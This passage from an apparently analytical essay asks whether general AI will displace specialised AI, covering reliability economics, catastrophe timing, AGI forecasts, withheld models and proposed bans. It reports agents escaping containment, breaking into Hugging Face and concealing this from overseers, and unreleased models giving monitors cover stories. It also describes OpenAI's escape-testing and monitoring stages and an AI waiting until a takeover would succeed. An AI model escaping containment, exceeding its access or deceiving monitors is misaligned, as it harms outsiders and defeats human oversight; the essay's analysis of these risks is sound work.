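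But a handful of companies in one industry is a small sample, and car crashes are unusually easy to notice and to blame on someone. If an AI wrongly rejects one insurance claim in 50, customers may never notice the pattern. The case that competition rewards reliability is therefore weakest where errors are hidden or harm people other than customers. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where the fear of falling behind may be strongest.

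Some evidence suggests that companies can become more cautious after trying agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. The share that let agents make some changes to live software after automated checks alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect who answered, so it does not establish a trend. It does show that adoption could fall if companies had deployed agents too early.

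### Delay, partial adoption or no adoption

The objection that general AI is too unreliable could mean that people will never adopt it, will adopt it only for some tasks, or will adopt it later than its supporters expect.

Many people have adopted general AI despite its unreliability. Hundreds of millions use general systems that make frequent mistakes, and programmers rely on them for hours every week.

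Adoption is currently partial. People use general systems most where errors do little damage or are easy to catch, and give them the least freedom where errors do serious damage. If reliability stopped improving, this pattern could be permanent. Specialised systems and people would keep the tasks where failure is most damaging, unless competition led companies to ignore the risk.

If reliability keeps improving, unreliability would only delay adoption. In the opening example, the system beats a person whose work is unchecked only when a failure costs less than $83. That limit rises very quickly as the system's success rate approaches the person's 98%.

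| System's success rate | Failure cost below which the system beats the person |
|---|---|
| 95% | $83 |
| 97% | $450 |
| 97.5% | $1,000 |
| 97.9% | $5,400 |
| 98% | Any |

The first two percentage points of improvement make automation worthwhile for tasks where a failure costs up to $450, and the last point makes it worthwhile for all the rest. The system does not have to be perfect, because once it is as reliable as the person, its lower running cost makes it the cheaper choice. Steady progress in reliability could therefore lead to little automation of high-stakes work for years and then make much of it worthwhile within a short time.

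Actual adoption would be less sudden. People's success rates differ from job to job, so systems would not catch up with everyone at once. AI errors may also be stranger or more damaging than human ones, which would raise L for the system alone. Companies would still need to reorganise, regulators would need to be persuaded, and developers would have to be willing to release the systems. A specialised system that was more reliable than both the person and the general system would also stay in use.

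General AI would remain excluded from high-stakes work only if it never became as reliable as the alternatives, or if institutions still refused to use it once it had. The slow spread of earlier technologies is no reason to expect either, since factories took up electricity slowly but did eventually switch.

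## Whether such systems would exist and be released before a catastrophe

The displacement argument assumes that general systems that outperform the alternatives will exist before any AI catastrophe. This premise would be true even if the systems appeared only a day before a catastrophe, or if they appeared and no catastrophe ever came. It would be false if a cruder AI caused a catastrophe first, or if nobody ever built such systems.

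Only arguments about AI risk that depend on wide deployment need the premise that such systems would exist and be released before a catastrophe. One example is the argument that people will put superior general systems in charge of power grids, banks and armies, and that misaligned systems will use those positions to seize control. If a catastrophe happened first, nobody would be left to put the systems in those positions.

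Users can adopt only what developers release, so the premise is not enough by itself. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians got the proof but not access to the system that found it.

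### The order of events

Suppose developers build general systems that outperform the alternatives at a constant rate of 10% a year, and a cruder AI causes a catastrophe at a constant rate of 2% a year. Years in which neither happens don't affect the order, so only the ratio of the two rates matters. If g is the rate for the systems and c is the rate for the catastrophe, the chance that the systems come first is

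g / (g + c) = 10/12 ≈ 83%.

Wide deployment is less likely than this because it takes time. If it took five years and the catastrophe rate stayed at 2%, the chance of reaching wide deployment without a catastrophe would be about 75%. If the new systems were themselves dangerous and raised the rate to 10%, the chance would be about 51%.

Nobody has measured either rate, and neither is likely to be constant. Both were practically zero in 1990, and they could start to rise at different times. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in one field ten years before anyone can build a superior general system. For those ten years, g is zero and c is 2%. Then g jumps to 20% while c stays at 2%. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the systems have a 91% chance of coming first. Their chance over the whole period is only 74%, because only the catastrophe could happen during the first ten years.

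The rates are not independent either, since the same progress can raise both.

| Rate for superior general systems | Rate for an earlier catastrophe | Chance that the systems come first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 83% |
| 20% | 4% | 83% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% |

If progress doubles both the rate at which general AI could arrive and the rate at which a catastrophe could occur, both events come closer, but which is likely to come first doesn't change. Progress makes the release of general AI before a catastrophe less likely only if it increases the danger faster than it increases general ability.

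GPT-6 Astra beat specialised systems at detecting and outlining objects. It is also OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, according to the company's *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The same skill could help a bank fix its software or help a criminal rob it.

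The rates can also fall together, because a pause in development delays both useful and dangerous systems. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

### Forecasts of AGI

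Some prominent researchers think that human-level general systems are close. In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, predicted AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he had expected earlier in the year. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala (2026) explains that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and that high scores on narrow tests would not be enough. Hassabis has proposed a test that involves training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and checking whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

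Shane Legg, another founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive task that people can typically do. Most people could not derive general relativity, so a system could meet Legg's definition and fail Hassabis's test. Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) that in November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

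Others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even with a test, the answer can depend on the software used with the model. On ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests.

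If Hassabis's AGI had an even chance of arriving within two and a half years, its arrival rate would be about 28% a year. With the catastrophe rate still at 2%, AGI would come first with a probability of about 93%. However, Hassabis's other warnings suggest that the danger is rising too. Kanchwala cites a report that Hassabis expects a serious security incident within roughly two years unless companies and governments raise their safety standards. Such an incident would probably fall far short of human extinction, but the warning gives little reason to keep the catastrophe rate, c, at 2% while raising the AGI rate, g.

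These forecasts also compare AI with people, whereas the premise requires general systems to outperform specialised systems as well, including on reliability. A system with every human cognitive ability might predict protein structures no better than a human biologist, which would make it much worse than AlphaFold. General systems that outperform specialised ones could therefore arrive some time after AGI. Hassabis, Legg, Huang and Brockman all work for companies that profit from excitement about AI, although that doesn't make their forecasts wrong.

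### Whether people would refuse to build them

The premise would also fail if people could build superior general systems but chose not to. Dung expects commercial and military incentives to prevent that choice, but considers three reasons for doubt.

Countries sometimes agree not to use a dangerous technology. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and Dung accepts that this is partly because of international agreements, but points out that there have been several near misses and that more countries now have the weapons than when the agreements began. A ban on AGI would also be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require large, conspicuous projects, contribute little to economic growth and are obviously dangerous, whereas AI could make many companies rich and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

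Dung's comparison is more persuasive for the end of the century than for the next few years, because it depends on the ability to build AGI spreading to many countries and even small groups. Only a few companies can now train the leading models, so a government that wanted to stop them would know which companies to target.

Another reason for doubt is self-interest. Almost nobody wants AI to disempower humanity, so there seems to be no incentive to build AI that might. Dung replies that the risk is neither obvious nor certain. New abilities can appear unexpectedly, so reasonable people can disagree about whether a particular system is dangerous. A developer who underestimates the danger may therefore build it anyway.

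This matters more when there are more developers. If each had an independent 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk, the chance that at least one does would be 27% with three developers and 88% with 20. In practice, developers read much of the same research and hire one another's staff, so their mistakes would not be independent. That makes it somewhat more likely that none of them badly underestimates the risk, and also that all of them do.

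The remaining possibility is that a weaker AI tries to take over, fails and does so much damage that humanity stops developing AI. Dung thinks this could happen but doubts we can count on it. If progress comes in jumps, there may never be an AI that is dangerous enough to frighten people but too weak to win. An AI capable of massive damage might also realise that it should wait until it is confident of success. Even after a warning, many developers would still have the incentive and ability to build AI.

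The events of 2026 were a small test of this last point. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, and that they tried to hide what they were doing while admitting to one another that it was against their instructions. OpenAI tightened its safeguards and later paused for 11 days, and two politicians proposed a ban. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within about two months of the break-in. This fits Dung's view that incentives persist after a warning, although nobody died, and people might react very differently to an incident that killed thousands.

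### Catastrophe by other routes

An AI can do enormous harm without being better than people at most things. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a malicious expert who designs a new weapon using a model that has powerful biological abilities but could be useless at tax law or planning a holiday. Because AI's abilities have developed so unevenly, the article predicts that the first society-wide risks will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous field and mediocre in everything else.

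The premise fails only if a catastrophe permanently stops developers from building superior general systems, as human extinction would. They could still build such systems after a cyberattack that shut down every hospital in Europe for a month.

Whether a narrow AI could take permanent control is disputed. Transformer holds that the risk of losing control of AI does depend on AGI, whereas Dung thinks superiority in a few important fields could be enough. Dung argues that AI would have other advantages over people, since it never tires, its copies can coordinate almost instantly, and a developer with enough computing power to train a model usually has enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies, perhaps millions.

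A million brilliant hackers could do immense damage, but controlling the world permanently would also require keeping power stations running and replacing broken chips. A system that could do all of that, or make people do it, would need fairly broad abilities. A narrow system could more plausibly cause a catastrophe with engineered diseases, since it would not need to govern people to kill them.

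General systems could also cause a catastrophe before they outperform the alternatives. The premise would then be false, even though widely deployed general AI had caused the catastrophe. Competition can push companies to deploy systems too early, so general systems could be widely deployed before they are reliable. Dung notes that some people already want to give AI access to military equipment for the sake of efficiency. If two rival armies each connected an error-prone general system to their missile defences, for fear that the other would do so first, one false alarm could start a war.

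A third route does not involve customers. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during internal tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that they also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The company had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking skills, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a model in ordinary use would behave this way. It does show that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, agents escaped their testing environments.

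A catastrophe caused by an internal model could prevent general AI from displacing specialised AI, even if general AI were superior. Suppose a company built a general system that outperformed everything else, used it only for its own research and lost control of it after six months. Hospitals, banks and armies would have had no chance to adopt it before the catastrophe.

These routes all make wide deployment before a catastrophe less likely, but none of them makes AI safer. Someone who rejects the premise because a narrow AI will probably kill everyone first still has good reason to worry about AI.

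Dung concedes that a disaster unrelated to AI, such as an all-out nuclear war, might halt technological progress, and advises readers to lower their confidence in the argument accordingly. If such disasters happened at a rate of 1% a year, the chance that superior general systems would come first would fall from about 83% (10/12) to about 77% (10/13). But such a disaster would also prevent the AI catastrophe, at least until people had rebuilt enough to resume the research.

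### Better systems that stay inside the developer

Even if superior general systems exist for decades without a catastrophe, developers might not release them. This is an objection to the conditional claim that users would widely deploy a more reliable general system, because users can't deploy a system that nobody offers them.

Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to them, both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely. In internal tests, the models have been hard to contain or control. Some hide their reasoning or give a "cover story" to satisfy the people and programs monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. There is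 also a debate about reserving the most advanced models for internal use.

Neither company denied this. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is hard to dispute after the Hugging Face break-in. Mills's sources are anonymous, and employees who worry about safety may be more willing to talk to a journalist, so it is difficult to judge how common their view is.

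Whether these models are counterexamples to the conditional depends on why the companies are withholding them. If a company withholds a model because it deceives its monitors, the model is not reliable, so the conditional's antecedent is false and the model is not a counterexample. But a company might also withhold a model that does exactly what its users ask, because some of them would ask for a new virus. That model could be more reliable than every alternative and still never reach the market, which would make it a true counterexample.

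OpenAI's rules cover both problems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders. EconoTimes describes what happens at each stage:

- During research, models have no live internet access while they train, and teams of OpenAI's models try to escape from the isolated environments to test them. Any model that gets online triggers an alert to the security team and an automatic halt to its work.
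- Before employees use a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
- Before release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says it has held back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

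These reviews seem more likely to delay releases than to prevent them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger safeguards. The framework also lets the company's leaders reject its safety advisers' recommendations. Some employees who spoke to Mills fear that executives will put profits first.

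The standard of evidence could become stricter. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue training their most advanced models by trial and error. Ideally, these would be as rigorous as the safety cases used in aviation, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted. If regulators insisted on aviation's standards before anyone knew how to meet them, even a very good system could be delayed for years.

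Scarce computing power could also lead a developer to keep a better system internal. Dung estimates that the developer of a powerful model might be able to run a million copies. With early 2026's 700 million weekly users, that would be only one copy for every 700 users. The developer might prefer to use its copies for AI research, since a copy that helps to build the next model could be worth more to it than one that answers customers' emails. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and that the use of AI in research and development explained most of the acceleration.

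A shortage of chips would probably limit adoption only for a while. The developer could at first sell access at a high price for the most valuable tasks, then lower the price as computing power became cheaper. Fears about safety could last much longer, since cheaper chips would not make a model easier to control.

Withholding the most advanced general models could help specialised AI to survive. Mills reports that some people want leading companies to keep these models in-house and offer the public separate products for fields such as science and mathematics. A chemist might then buy a chemistry product without having access to the general model behind it. Most customers would still be using specialised systems even though general AI had become very powerful.

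### Legal limits on release

Governments could also prevent developers from releasing a better system. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in the US Congress. The bill would come close to banning the systems that the displacement argument describes. It would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines to include AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

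The bill would also pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would then need the department's final approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill would outlaw systems with certain "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons.

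Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. One of the six characteristics is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. Based on the wording Reason quotes, its argument has merit for the leading models, but a simple program that reads X-rays would have none of the six characteristics, so the bill would favour specialised AI.

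The ban would affect the premise as well as the conditional, because it covers internal use as well as public release. If everyone obeyed it, superior general systems would not exist in the United States, and the premise that they exist could fail. Voluntary withholding would not affect the premise, because the company still has the system.

The bill has not become law, and its prospects look poor while President Donald Trump is in office. Trump describes AI as a race with China and has condemned what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" it. Casar has suggested a narrower bill against AI that repeatedly designs better AI, which might attract some Republican support. Such a bill could slow the arrival of better systems without restricting the sale of existing ones.

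Weaker laws would leave more room for release. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes another US bill, which would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying advanced AI. Developers that ignored this requirement would be fined at least $1 million a day. The largest companies might be able to afford the minimum fine, which comes to $365 million a year. Some requirements are already emerging in California and the European Union, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with them. The framework covers risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A duty to assess and reduce such risks is much less restrictive than a ban.

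### Whether rivals would release anyway

The obvious reply is that if one developer withholds a better system, another will release one. Suppose the best system available to customers does a job correctly 96% of the time. Company A has a general system that succeeds 99% of the time but keeps it internal, while Company B releases a general system that succeeds 97% of the time. Users who want the best performance will switch to B's system. General AI still spreads, but it makes three times as many errors as A's system would have made.

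*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises an OpenAI post arguing that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The same worry applies to countries. Casar acknowledged to Roll Call that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would require the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would not depend on reaching them.

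The reply is strongest when the reason for withholding a system is particular to one company, such as a shortage of chips or an unusually cautious board. It is weaker when a company withholds its system because nobody knows how to control it. Company B would then have the same problem as company A, and could face the same lawsuits and angry customers if it released its own system. It might still release it if it underestimated the danger, which is Dung's point about having many developers.

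How long company A can withhold its system therefore depends largely on how far behind the least cautious capable rival is. If that rival needs six months to catch up, company A can delay wide deployment by about six months. The delay could be much longer if the rival needs chips or methods it cannot obtain.

OpenAI proposes that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit. It has not said where the limits should be or how a developer would prove its safeguards work before passing the first one. Even if every company agreed, the limits might do little to prevent displacement. A general system that was only slightly better than people and specialised software at most jobs could fall below the first limit and still be the best product on the market. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban even that system.
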